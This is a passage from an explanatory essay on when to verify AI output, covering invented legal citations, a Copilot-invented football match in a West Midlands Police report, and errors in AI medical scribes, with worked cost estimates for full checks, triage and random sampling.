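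People also seem to have treated the citations as details. The barrister compared her error to a wrong label on a tin that contains the right product, and the taxpayer couldn't see what difference it made if her cases weren't real. Both made these excuses after they were caught, so the excuses may not show what either was thinking when she wrote her documents. But they suggest that the rule of thumb can fail when someone takes a court case seriously and still thinks that little depends on a single citation.

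Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win despite invented citations, because they were right on the merits (AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026)). In Ayinde's case, however, the legal claim was wrong as well as the citation. A lawyer who had looked for a real case to replace El Gendi would have had a good chance of noticing that the statute says "may".

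All of this evidence comes from failures. Plenty of lawyers under pressure sign work that a colleague has researched and cite nothing false, and no one has compared them with the lawyers who submitted false citations.

### A duty to check every citation

The High Court says anyone who uses AI for legal research must check the results against an authoritative source, such as the National Archives' free database of judgments, before using them in their work. The duty is the same for a housing claim and an £89 million lawsuit, and it also covers lawyers who rely on somebody else's research. One US state changed its rules in 2026 to require people to verify that the authorities in their filings "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The American Bar Association is more flexible and says the amount of checking depends on the tool and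 the task.

Requiring lawyers to check every citation wastes less time than it seems to, because choosing which ones to check also takes time. Suppose a brief cites 20 cases and each takes a minute to look up, so a full check takes 20 minutes. If a lawyer instead spends 30 seconds per citation deciding which are important, then looks up five, the job takes 15 minutes, only five minutes less than the full check.

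The barrister and the law centre paid £4,000 between them. At £200 an hour, that is 20 hours' work, or 1,200 minutes. Saving five minutes per brief is worth that risk only if fewer than one brief in 240 has an invented case among the citations the lawyer doesn't check. To be 95% confident of that, a firm would have to check about 720 briefs in full and find no invented cases.

The flat duty is harder to justify to a lawyer who is tempted not to check at all, which saves the whole 20 minutes. On the same figures, a full check is worth the time only if more than one brief in 60 contains an invented case. A lawyer with a good AI model might reasonably think that fewer of their briefs do. But the £4,000 loss leaves out the regulator's investigation, the court's time and the risk to the client. If the loss is $39,000 and the lawyer's time is worth $400 an hour, a full check is worthwhile if more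 than about one brief in 290 contains an invented case. As with the benefits officer, much of the harm falls on other people, so courts have good reason not to leave the choice to the lawyer.

Looking up a few citations at random is a better shortcut than picking out the important ones, because it takes no thought. It works well when a document contains many invented citations. Five random citations from Al-Haroun's 45 would have had a 93% chance of including at least one fake, which would be reason enough to check the rest. But many recent entries in Charlotin's database list only one invented case. If a brief has one fake among 20 citations, checking five at random will miss it 75% of the time.

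A duty to check every citation works better than triage here because looking one up takes hardly longer than deciding to skip it, and because an invented citation looks just like a real one. The invented case *El Gendi* had a plausible name and a genuine reference number. Software could make checking every citation an even easier choice. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for this from the Free Law Project, a nonprofit.

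Looking up a citation only shows that the case exists, though. The other 27 cases in Al-Haroun's papers were real, but many didn't contain the words quoted from them or had nothing to do with the point they were cited for. The High Court made a small error of this kind in its own judgment, saying that the judge in Mata fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 each. They had to pay a single $5,000 between them.

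Finding such errors requires reading the cases. At ten minutes each, all 45 would take seven and a half hours, so here it makes sense to spend the most time on the cases the argument depends on. A lawyer could look up all 45, find the quoted words in each, and read five or six closely. The lawyer is still doing triage, but only to decide how thoroughly to check each case, since every citation gets at least a quick lookup.

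Someone specific also has to be responsible for checking citations. Lawyers were responsible for theirs long before ChatGPT, yet by Vaquill AI's count, US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. More use of AI and better detection probably account for some of that rise, but the High Court concluded that guidance alone wasn't enough. If three lawyers all have a duty to check the same brief, each can assume that the others have done it. Haringey Law Centre now tells its staff to check every citation from any barrister, which at least makes it clear whose job it is.

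Another proposal in the Lawyer Ex Machina newsletter would have people attach a copy of any unpublished case they cite, so somebody would have to find the case before filing. The lawyers in Mata attached copies of invented cases, so the copy would have to come from a court or a recognised database, where the other side can find the same text.

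## An invented football match in a police report: hidden stakes

The stakes of an error are hidden when the person deciding whether to check for it cannot see them. Unlike a lawyer citing a judgment to a court, someone who looks up a background fact at work often can't know who will rely on it, or for what. In one such case, on September 5, 2025, the intelligence manager for a police operation in Birmingham used Copilot to find out when the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv had last played in the UK. The club was due to play Aston Villa in the city on November 6. The search produced a match that never took place, and seven weeks later West Midlands Police included it in a report supporting a ban on Maccabi's supporters.

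### Two wrong accounts and a correction

In the report, the force wrote that Maccabi had last played in the UK on November 9, 2023, against the London club West Ham United. MPs on the Home Affairs Committee asked about this match on December 1, 2025. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, said it came from "social media scraping" and not from AI. On January 6, 2026, he told the committee that the force did not use AI and that the match came from a Google search.

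The police inspectorate had heard otherwise from another person at the force, who said the match came from Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination" (Cooke, 2026, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*). Guildford corrected his evidence on January 12 and retired four days later.

The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) accepts that he did not mislead MPs on purpose, because nobody had told him about the Copilot search, which was apparently unauthorised. But others in the force knew about it by January 6, and the committee criticised him for not finding out in the five weeks between the hearings.

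### From a search to a decision

In a letter to the committee, Guildford (2026) traced the claim from the search to the report. In large British police operations, a gold commander sets the strategy, a silver commander plans how to carry it out, and bronze commanders each run one part. The report went to Birmingham's safety advisory group, a council body where the police and others advise on safety at events. The table also shows what each person could have known about the stakes at the time.

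| Date in 2025 | Who had the claim | What they did with it | What they could know about the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 5 | Intelligence manager | Searched with Copilot and emailed the result to the silver commander | The match was sensitive, but the force planned to admit away supporters |
| From September 5 | Silver commander | Noted it in the plan for the operation | The plan would shape how police handled the match |
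| September 17 | Senior officers at the first gold meeting | Heard it in a briefing from the intelligence manager | Much the same |
| October 23 | Silver commander, with approval from the top of the force | Put it in the written report | The ban was a national controversy, and the report had to justify it |
| October 24 | Safety advisory group | Received the report and confirmed the ban | The same |

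Guildford's letter gives the subject of the search but not the exact question or Copilot's reply. A football officer had also searched Google, but the letter doesn't mention what that search found. It also doesn't explain how the match got from the plan into the report. The silver commander wrote both, so the simplest explanation is that the commander reused the earlier notes.

The purpose of the information changed between the third and fourth rows. On October 1, a West Midlands officer spoke to Dutch police about disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. The force then dropped its plan to admit away supporters, and on October 16 the advisory group decided that they should get no tickets. The prime minister publicly called this the wrong decision. The group agreed to meet again, and its chair asked the police for written evidence that was "robust and capable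 of carrying the weight which may be placed on it".

Hidden stakes can therefore explain why nobody checked the match in September, but not in October, when everyone involved could see that the report mattered. Yet Cooke found that some of its contents had never gone through the force's intelligence unit, and that the bronze commander for intelligence had no part in preparing it.

One likely reason is that the claim no longer looked like something from a quick search, because it had been in an official plan for weeks and senior officers had heard it without objecting. The intelligence manager knew where the match came from but couldn't foresee the report. At least some of the people who approved the report were unaware that Copilot was involved, though they knew what the report was for.

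Nobody seems to have tried to use the match for anything practical. Maccabi's supposed recent visit to London was the obvious one to ask about, and a call to West Ham or the London police would have exposed the mistake at once. Cooke notes that the force spoke only to the Dutch police, and apparently not police in other places where Maccabi had played more recently.

### How much the invented match mattered

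The invented match did not cause the ban. The advisory group decided on the ban a week before the silver commander finished the written report, and Cooke, whose team reviewed recordings of the earlier meetings, found that the police did not mention the match in them. The match was also in the force's plan when the force still intended to admit away supporters. By the time the group received the report, Maccabi had announced that it would refuse any tickets, according to the Joint Audit Committee's *Publication of Statement of Accounts 2025/26 Annual Governance Statements* (2026).

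Some summaries get this wrong. The OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, blames the ban on false information from Copilot. The police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), says the October 24 briefing "underpinned" the ban, which can be true only of the decision to keep it. The invented match may still have had some influence, because, as Cooke points out, the commanders would have had the report's errors in mind when they recommended the ban.

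The account of Amsterdam mattered much more. The Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records that Guildford agreed at the January hearing that the conversation with the Dutch police had been the "tipping point". The force also had real grounds for concern, including expected protests and intelligence about a call for some local people to arm themselves.

Besides the invented match, Cooke lists seven inaccuracies in the report, all about Amsterdam. For example, the force wrote that Maccabi supporters had thrown members of the public into a river. The Dutch police told inspectors that one person, a Maccabi supporter, had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The force also wrote that the Dutch had deployed 5,000 officers, but the Dutch commanders told the inspectors it was 1,200. Errors like these made the supporters look more dangerous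 than the evidence justified, whereas the sentence about West Ham, as Cooke quotes it, accuses no one. In the terms of the FDA's guidance, the decision had serious consequences but the invented match had little influence on it.

Copilot may have had more influence through other errors. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the force's main claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. Some of the AI material was in a letter that the gold commander sent to the advisory group's chair on October 10, six days before the ban. The committee doesn't specify which claims came from Copilot, so readers can't separate the AI system's errors from the officers'. People certainly made some without its help. Guildford called the figure of 5,000 officers a "professional assumption", and Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had affected the force's assessment, with officers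 giving too much weight to evidence for what they already believed.

The invented match hardly affected the decision to impose the ban, and probably did most of its harm afterwards, by making the force look unreliable. It was the easiest claim to disprove, because anyone can look up whether two football clubs played each other. What the Dutch police said on October 1 can no longer be established, because nobody recorded the call and the officer threw away his handwritten notes. The invented match also led the chief constable to give Parliament two wrong explanations.

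### When a background fact becomes evidence

The sentence about West Ham had low stakes in September and high stakes in October because people were using it for different things. A mistake about an old fixture may waste a few minutes of a planner's time, but it can lose a police force the public's trust if the force makes it while defending a disputed ban.

The cost of an error in Lijo's model, c, should therefore be an average over all the ways people might use the output. Suppose it takes two minutes to look up a fixture, Copilot gets one such fact in 20 wrong, and an error in a planning note wastes ten minutes. A check would save half a minute on average, so it isn't worth doing. But suppose the fact might also end up in a document where an error would lead to 300 hours of hearings, letters and corrections. If the chance of that is more than about one in 600, the check is worth doing.

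Hardly anyone could estimate such a small chance. An intelligence manager who asks "what happens if this is wrong?" will naturally think of the planning note and underestimate the stakes, even if they consider the question honestly.

However, checking every background fact at the start would waste time. Suppose 100 facts go into planning notes and one of them later reaches the important document. On the same figures, checking all 100 at the start takes 200 minutes. Waiting takes about 52 minutes, with about 50 lost to small mistakes and two spent checking the one fact that has become important. Leaving the match unchecked on September 5 was arguably reasonable, as long as somebody was going to check it before October 24.

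The stakes were easier to see in Deloitte's 2025 report for the Australian government, which had faults in its references and a quotation. A reference is evidence as soon as someone adds it to a report, and the report's author knows that the client will receive it. In this respect the case is closer to the lawyers' invented citations than to the football match. But in both the police report and Deloitte's, the errors were in details that an author could easily consider secondary and that a reader might use to judge the rest.

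### Labelling unverified text

The intelligence manager could have written "from Copilot, not checked" next to the match, which takes a few seconds. The note would not have revealed the error by itself, but it would have given the silver commander a reason to look the match up before putting it in the report.

A label also helps only if people keep it when they copy the text. The match was copied from the search into an email, from the email into the plan, and then into the report. If people keep a label four times in five when they reuse text, only about half the labels remain after three copies. People can also leave the label out of a spoken briefing, like the one on September 17. A person who has used an AI tool without permission has a good reason not to add a label at all.

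If most of the text in an office carries the same warning, people will probably stop noticing it, much as developers stop reading approval prompts. Noting the source of every important claim, whether or not it came from AI, would be more useful. That takes longer, but a note reading "our assumption" beside the claim about 5,000 Dutch officers would have drawn attention to a worse error than the invented match. A record of sources would also have let Guildford answer the MPs' question correctly the first time.

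### Checking again at each new use

A second check of each claim against a reliable source would almost certainly have caught the invented match before the report was sent. It would also have caught several of the more serious errors, because the force already had official Dutch reports that contradicted them.

If the report contained 60 factual claims and each took ten minutes to check, checking them all would have taken ten hours, and the force had up to a week. Preparing for and policing the match cost £1.2 million, according to the local police and crime commissioner's draft statement, published by the Joint Audit Committee. Ten hours of an officer's time would have added little to that.

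Recognising a new use is harder. An email, a plan, a briefing and a report are all different uses, but checking the same fixture four times would be silly. The silver commander, copying from an existing plan, may not have thought of the report as a new use. A more practical rule is to check a claim when it first leaves the organisation or is first used to justify a decision about other people. It is easy to notice when a claim leaves the organisation, because somebody has to send the document. Under this rule, the invented match would have needed one check, in October.

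It also matters who does the second check. Officers who have already recommended a ban are badly placed to find the weaknesses in their own case, especially if confirmation bias helped produce it. The bronze commander for intelligence would have been a better choice. The chair's request for robust evidence didn't lead to such a check, so an organisation probably has to name someone to do it and set aside time for it.

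### Making the final user responsible

It is easy to write a policy that holds the final user responsible, but checking then takes more work, because the last person to use a claim usually knows the least about where it came from and may have to start from the beginning.

In this case it isn't clear who the final user was. The silver commander wrote the report, senior officers approved it, and the advisory group relied on it. The police and crime commissioner, who oversees the force, told MPs that the group was accountable for the ban. The Home Affairs Committee held the city council ultimately responsible but found that the police had been the main influence. Like the lawyers who signed each other's work, each of these people could assume that someone else had checked.

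The committee thought the group should have questioned the account of Amsterdam, since those events were on the public record. But it concluded that such groups are not equipped to challenge the evidence they receive. A council official who doubts one police claim can look it up, but checking a whole intelligence report would mean repeating the force's work without its access to sources.

Responsibility may still make people more careful next time. In August 2026, the IOPC announced it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. One officer allegedly failed to make sure the report was accurate. The investigation had not reached any findings, and the IOPC stressed that disciplinary proceedings might not follow.

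The first user matters as well as the last, because the first one knows the source. It would be harsh to blame someone in September for not foreseeing a political crisis in October. But once the ban was in the news, a person who remembered an unchecked Copilot answer could have sent the silver commander a one-line warning. That would have been the easiest way to stop the error, though it depends on the person remembering one search among many and knowing that its result was in the report.

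### Suspending the tool

The force's acting chief constable, Scott Green, instead stopped the use of Copilot "until further notice" and promised training, according to The JC's *West Midlands Police pauses use of AI following Maccabi match hallucination*. A suspension stops the tool's useful work along with its errors. It also may not have prevented this search, since the intelligence manager apparently had no permission to use Copilot anyway.

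The suspension does not bind other forces, because chief constables decide which tools their own forces use, as the policing minister told Parliament (Jones, 2026, *Police*). By June 2026, the commissioner's draft statement already covered how to oversee the return of the suspended tools. It also included a more basic concern, that nobody had compared Copilot's answer with other sources. Officers would have the same problem without AI if they copied an invented fixture from a website into a plan.

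## AI-drafted medical notes: costs that come later or add up

A doctor reading an AI-drafted medical note knows that a wrong dose or a missing allergy can hurt someone, whereas the intelligence manager in Birmingham couldn't foresee who would rely on the invented match. But the harm from an error in a note may come years later and in another clinic, so the stakes are delayed. The risk in any one note is also small, but it adds up because a health service produces millions of notes.

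An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the record of it. It transcribes the audio and identifies who said what. A language model then summarizes what seems important under headings such as history, examination and plan. The doctor reads the draft, corrects it and signs it.

An AI scribe can make errors at each step. According to *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a 2026 review, a scribe that confuses the speakers can turn a doctor's question into something the patient reported, or a relative's illness into the patient's own. While writing the note, it can record a symptom the patient denied as one they have. The note still reads as if a clinician wrote it, which may discourage close reading.

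Doctors have good reasons to use AI scribes anyway. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a trial in which two scribes improved some measures of burnout, although clinically significant inaccuracies still occurred.

### How many notes contain errors

The best figures from real clinics come from the University of California, Davis, where 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024. For *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), the physicians rated 356 of the notes the scribe had drafted for them. They found omissions in 18%, invented information in 11.5%, and details wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. They had no concerns about 68%.

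In 19 drafts (5.3%), the physicians found an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected, such as an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain. They had volunteered for the pilot, and most rated fewer drafts than Taylor and colleagues had asked for, so the rates may not hold for other doctors.

In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) tested seven commercial scribes on the same eight consultations performed by actors, and had four doctors rate how serious each error was.

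| Type of error | Share of all errors | Share of this type rated severe |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 83.8% | 5.3% |
| Factual inaccuracy | 8.3% | 17.6% |
| Invented information | 7.8% | 18.8% |

The typical omission was much less serious than the typical invention, but omissions were so common that they made up 60% of the severe errors. A doctor who checks a draft only for false statements would therefore miss most of the severe errors.

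*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) also compared AI scribes on identical material. The researchers ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three products, which produced 565 notes. AI models proposed possible errors, and other AI reviewers rejected every one they could reasonably argue against. At least one error remained in 31.3% of the notes. The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medication.

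That rate depends heavily on how strict the reviewers were. Fox and colleagues had one of the AI models review the candidate errors from 115 of the notes again, this time keeping anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with an error rose from 28% to 97%. A hospital that compares two suppliers' error rates therefore learns little unless the same reviewers counted the errors for both.

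These counts also don't show whether doctors would do better writing the notes themselves. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found six omissions. When six physicians wrote up the same cases without AI, they left out the same item in 21 of 36 notes, so some omissions are probably sensible choices to keep the note short.

### Twenty approved scribes in Ontario

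Public bodies have found similar errors. In May 2026, the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* examined how the province had approved 20 AI scribes for doctors to buy. Supply Ontario, the procurement agency, had sent each bidder two simulated recordings and asked medical professionals to assess the resulting notes.

Twelve of the 20 approved scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine invented information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two test recordings. Two recordings are too few to estimate an error rate, but errors must be fairly common if all 20 scribes made at least one.

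Accuracy counted for 4% of a bidder's score and had no minimum, so a scribe could have scored zero on it and still won approval. Evaluators also didn't watch the bidders produce their notes, so bidders could have run a recording several times and sent the best result. The auditor recommended giving accuracy more weight. Supply Ontario disagreed, but accepted the need for minimum scores.

Ontario relied on doctors to catch the errors. They received guidelines on reviewing notes but didn't have to confirm in the software that they had done so. British regulators also rely on clinicians. Fox and colleagues explain that the British regulator doesn't treat a scribe that summarises a consultation as a medical device if a clinician reviews the summary. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that none of the 27 scribes in use is regulated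 as one. As with Canada's low-risk drafts, light oversight makes sense only if the person who later reads the text does so carefully.

### What doctors correct before signing

Doctors correct a lot in AI-drafted notes. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared drafts with the final versions of 200 notes that clinicians had edited. About 27% of the edits concerned medication. In one example, a clinician changed "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 mg. But comparing drafts with final notes can't reveal an error that is in both.

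Of the 960 notes with editing data in the Davis pilot, physicians signed 14.9% without changing a word. That isn't necessarily careless, since about two-thirds of the rated drafts needed no correction. It is harder to explain why one physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%, when all of them used the same scribe. Some of this difference must be style, and Taylor and colleagues did not link the edits to the errors.

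Few studies directly measure whether reviewers catch errors. *For the record*, a 2026 review, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, but a garbled word is easier to notice than a missing fact. In the emergency department study, the AI system invented a splint and a dressing, and all of the six physicians except the least experienced removed them. This is encouraging, but it concerns a single error.

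Other evidence suggests that doctors are better at rejecting bad drafts than at spotting subtle gaps. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) compares 132 AI-drafted replies that clinicians used with 1,438 that they discarded. An automated reviewer found 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded one. But failures to tell a patient to seek more urgent care were 1.1 percentage points more common in the used drafts. That difference is only one or two messages, so it could easily be chance.

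### A missing allergy

In one consultation that Fox and colleagues tested, the doctor asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the scribe's note contained a prescription and no allergy status. Scribes can also record the wrong status. In a simulation described in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe recorded a prawn allergy as "nil known".

Suppose the patient said that penicillin once made her throat swell, but the AI-drafted note leaves this out. The doctor has just heard it and prescribes a different antibiotic, so spending a minute correcting the note would not improve her treatment that day.

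A few months later, another doctor copies the history from the old note into a new one. Doctors commonly did this long before AI scribes. Fox and colleagues cite a 2010 study of hospital records in which 54–78% of the text in successive notes was duplicated. After two or three copies, the history looks well established. If it shows no allergy, a reader may assume that several doctors asked about one.

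Two years after the first visit, the patient goes to an evening clinic with a chest infection. The doctor on duty sees no allergy in the record and prescribes amoxicillin, a kind of penicillin. The patient may still avoid harm if the doctor asks about allergies again, a pharmacist has an older record, or the patient recognises the drug's name. But if the patient is confused or very ill, the doctor may have only the record to rely on.

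An invented allergy can do harm too. In another test consultation, the patient had chest pain and the answer to the allergy question was inaudible. The scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

### Why the first doctor never finds out

If the patient reacts to the amoxicillin, the evening doctor treats her and adds the allergy to the record. The allergy looks newly discovered, so nobody has a reason to search for a two-year-old recording, and the first doctor probably never hears about the reaction.

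Even a doctor who heard about every reaction would be slow to learn about the scribe's errors. Suppose a doctor signs 5,000 notes a year without checking them, the scribe drops an allergy from one note in 1,000, and one in 50 of those omissions eventually leads to a reaction. The omissions would then cause an average of one reaction every ten years. After five years without a reaction, the doctor could reasonably feel that the scribe was reliable. The participants who learned within seconds whether a chatbot was right had a much better chance of noticing its errors.

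An AI-drafted note may also cause a smaller problem for the next clinician. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* describes an anonymous online post by a clinician in a rehabilitation unit who received an AI-written discharge summary from another hospital. The summary listed the patient's new drugs but left out the reason for an unusual combination of painkillers and whether the patient had had a seizure. One post can't show how common this is. The hospital that sent the summary might never learn that it was inadequate.

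### Documented and plausible harm

Some harm to patients is documented. 星島日報's *英國NHS警告* (2026), a Chinese-language newspaper report on warnings from an NHS watchdog, describes a scribe that frightened a patient by recording "no demyelination" (no damage to the coating around the nerves) as serious nerve damage. In *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026), a patient found a false claim about drug use in a medical letter. Such a claim could affect how later doctors treat her, but the only documented harm so far is the false record itself.

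The evidence of physical injury is much weaker. The physicians at Davis rated the harm an error could do if nobody corrected it. The Ontario auditor wrote that inaccurate notes could lead to harmful treatment. Fox and colleagues used no real patients. The reaction to amoxicillin is plausible but hypothetical, so it shouldn't count as an injury caused by a scribe.

Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026), in *AI Scribes*, call the safety of scribes an urgent unanswered question. They don't consider current systems demonstrably unsafe, and they point out that exhausted doctors make documentation errors too. Among other measures, they suggest mandatory reporting of incidents involving generative medical AI. Reporting would help most with errors that somebody traces to a scribe. An allergy missing from a note might never be reported, so a low number of reported injuries would be only mildly reassuring.

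### Ten million notes

When each note carries only a small expected loss, having a large number of notes doesn't by itself justify checking them all, as an invented example shows. A health service produces ten million notes a year. One in 1,000 contains an error that costs £500 on average, counting all later harm, and checking a note costs £1.50.

The expected loss is £500 ÷ 1,000, or 50p per note. A check costs £1.50, so even a perfect one would lose £1 per note. Over the year, the errors cost £5 million and checking every note would cost £15 million. With 100 million notes, both figures would be ten times as large, and checking would still cost more than it saved. Checking saves money only when more than three notes in 1,000 contain such an error, however many notes there are.

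These figures are much more favourable to the scribe than the evidence is, so they don't justify signing real notes unread. The 2026 review cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft, which would cost £4.50 at £60 an hour. If 5.3% of drafts contain a potentially serious error, as in the Davis pilot, editing every draft is worthwhile if leaving such an error in place costs more than about £85 on average. That seems likely for errors in doses and diagnoses.

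### Errors with a shared cause

Finding an error is more useful if other errors share its cause. A doctor who finds a one-off error can correct one note, but reporting an error caused by a software fault may let the maker prevent thousands of others.

Fox and colleagues found what looks like such a fault. In 22 consultations, and in both of its note formats, one product left out the diagnosis that the doctor had told the patient. In one case the doctor said the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the advice for it but not the diagnosis. The other two products made no errors of this kind. The maker could probably fix the fault by changing how the software builds a note.

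Different products can also fail in the same way. In the study by Draper and colleagues, four of the seven scribes added a diagnosis the doctor hadn't suggested, all in the same consultation about a prostate problem. Doctors who compared notes from several products might take the agreement as confirmation.

Suppose that all the errors in the invented example come from one fault. As with the audits of drafts, a random sample has a 95% chance of including at least one error if its size is about three divided by the error rate, which here is about 3,000 notes. Checking them costs £4,500. If the health service finds the fault in the first month and the maker repairs it at once, the service avoids eleven months of errors, which would have cost about £4.6 million. If the errors are unrelated, the same sample contains three on average, and correcting them saves only £1,500.

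So volume does matter when errors share a cause. The sample needs about 3,000 notes whether the service produces 100,000 a year or ten million, but the benefit of fixing the fault grows with the number of notes it would have affected. A clinic that writes 5,000 notes a year would lose £2,500 to this fault, which is less than the price of the sample. Checking a sample therefore makes more sense for the scribe's maker or a national health service than for a single clinic.

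A reviewer who sees one wrong drug name in a sample of 3,000 notes may correct it and move on. Two similar errors are more likely to suggest a pattern, and the sample has about an 80% chance of including at least two. Fixing the cause protects only future notes, so somebody still has to find the faulty notes already in patients' records, including any copies.

### What random sampling adds to triage

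People who choose which outputs to check by the consequences of an error focus on those that look important, so a fault in routine notes can last for years. Checking a random sample gives routine notes the same chance of being checked as any others. It also lets doctors estimate the error rate instead of guessing it, and it can reveal a fault before anyone is hurt. This partly replaces the feedback doctors lack when harm is delayed.

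Checking a sample can't replace the doctor's own review. A sample of 3,000 from ten million leaves 99.97% of the notes unchecked, almost certainly including the one with the missing allergy. Doctors still need to read the parts of each note where an error would be most dangerous. Fox and colleagues suggest checking allergies and medication closely, and looking for examinations that never took place and plans recorded as already carried out. One AI scribe, for example, recorded a heart tracing as done when the patient still had to book it.

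Smaller samples are useful for common problems. Fox and colleagues reviewed 115 notes twice and found an error rate of 27.8%, with a 95% interval from 20.5% to 36.6%. A hospital could learn from a sample of this size that its scribe often makes errors, but not which of two similar products is better.

The sample also has to be random, and someone has to finish reviewing it. At Davis, completing the rating form took a median of 38 seconds, yet most physicians didn't rate the 20 notes they were asked to. Busy doctors may skip the longest or most complicated notes, where errors could be more common. It would be better for a hospital to have a computer pick the notes and pay someone to review them. The hospital also has to keep sampling because a scribe's maker can update the model behind it at any time, as Coiera and Fraile-Navarro point out. Reviewing 60 notes a week would cost little, but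 it would take almost a year to reach 3,000.

### An omission leaves nothing to see

The 95% figure holds only if the reviewer recognises the error. A reviewer can sometimes spot an invented examination from the note alone, for instance when the consultation took place by telephone. But a note that lists no allergy looks the same whether the patient has none or the scribe left one out. A reviewer who has only the notes would miss such omissions even if the sample grew from 3,000 to three million.

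The doctor who signs the note was in the room, but a reviewer who samples notes later needs the recording or a full transcript, and may still miss things. In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians reviewed medical summaries and found 50.4% of the known omissions unaided. With software that flagged possible omissions, the figure rose to 79.0%, but this counts every omission the software flagged, whether or not the clinician acted on it.

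AI reviewers do even worse when simply asked to look for problems. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Fox and colleagues gave them the transcript and had them separately score a correct note and a flawed copy of that note. The reviewers scored the flawed copy lower 79–94% of the time when it contained added or altered information, but only 50–63% of the time when it left out a fact, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

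Having the AI list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note helped it find omissions. The more sensitive version of this method caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the good ones. People may not share the AI's difficulty with omissions, since physicians in a planted-error study cited by Fox and colleagues caught them about as often as other errors. A human reviewer could still use the same method on the recording, starting with what the patient said about allergies.

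If a reviewer finds only half the omissions, a sample of 3,000 notes has a 78% chance of revealing the fault, and raising that chance back to 95% takes about 6,000 notes. Listening to 6,000 ten-minute recordings takes 1,000 hours, which costs £60,000 at £60 an hour. That is far more than £4,500 but still small compared with the £4.6 million that an early repair would save in the invented example.

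Keeping the recordings is a harder problem. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro cite a survey in which a meaningful proportion of patients said they might withhold sensitive information from a doctor if a device was always listening. Storing every consultation could lead more patients to do this, and reviewers can't find a problem that a patient never mentioned. A health service could randomly select a small share of consultations, ask those patients for permission, and delete the recordings after the review. Patients who refuse may differ from those who agree, so the sample would no longer be perfectly random.

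Patients can also check their own notes, since they know what they told the doctor. A patient found the false claim about mushrooms, and someone who reads that she has no allergies may remember describing one. A patient who is very ill or can't read the language of the note would need someone else to check it.
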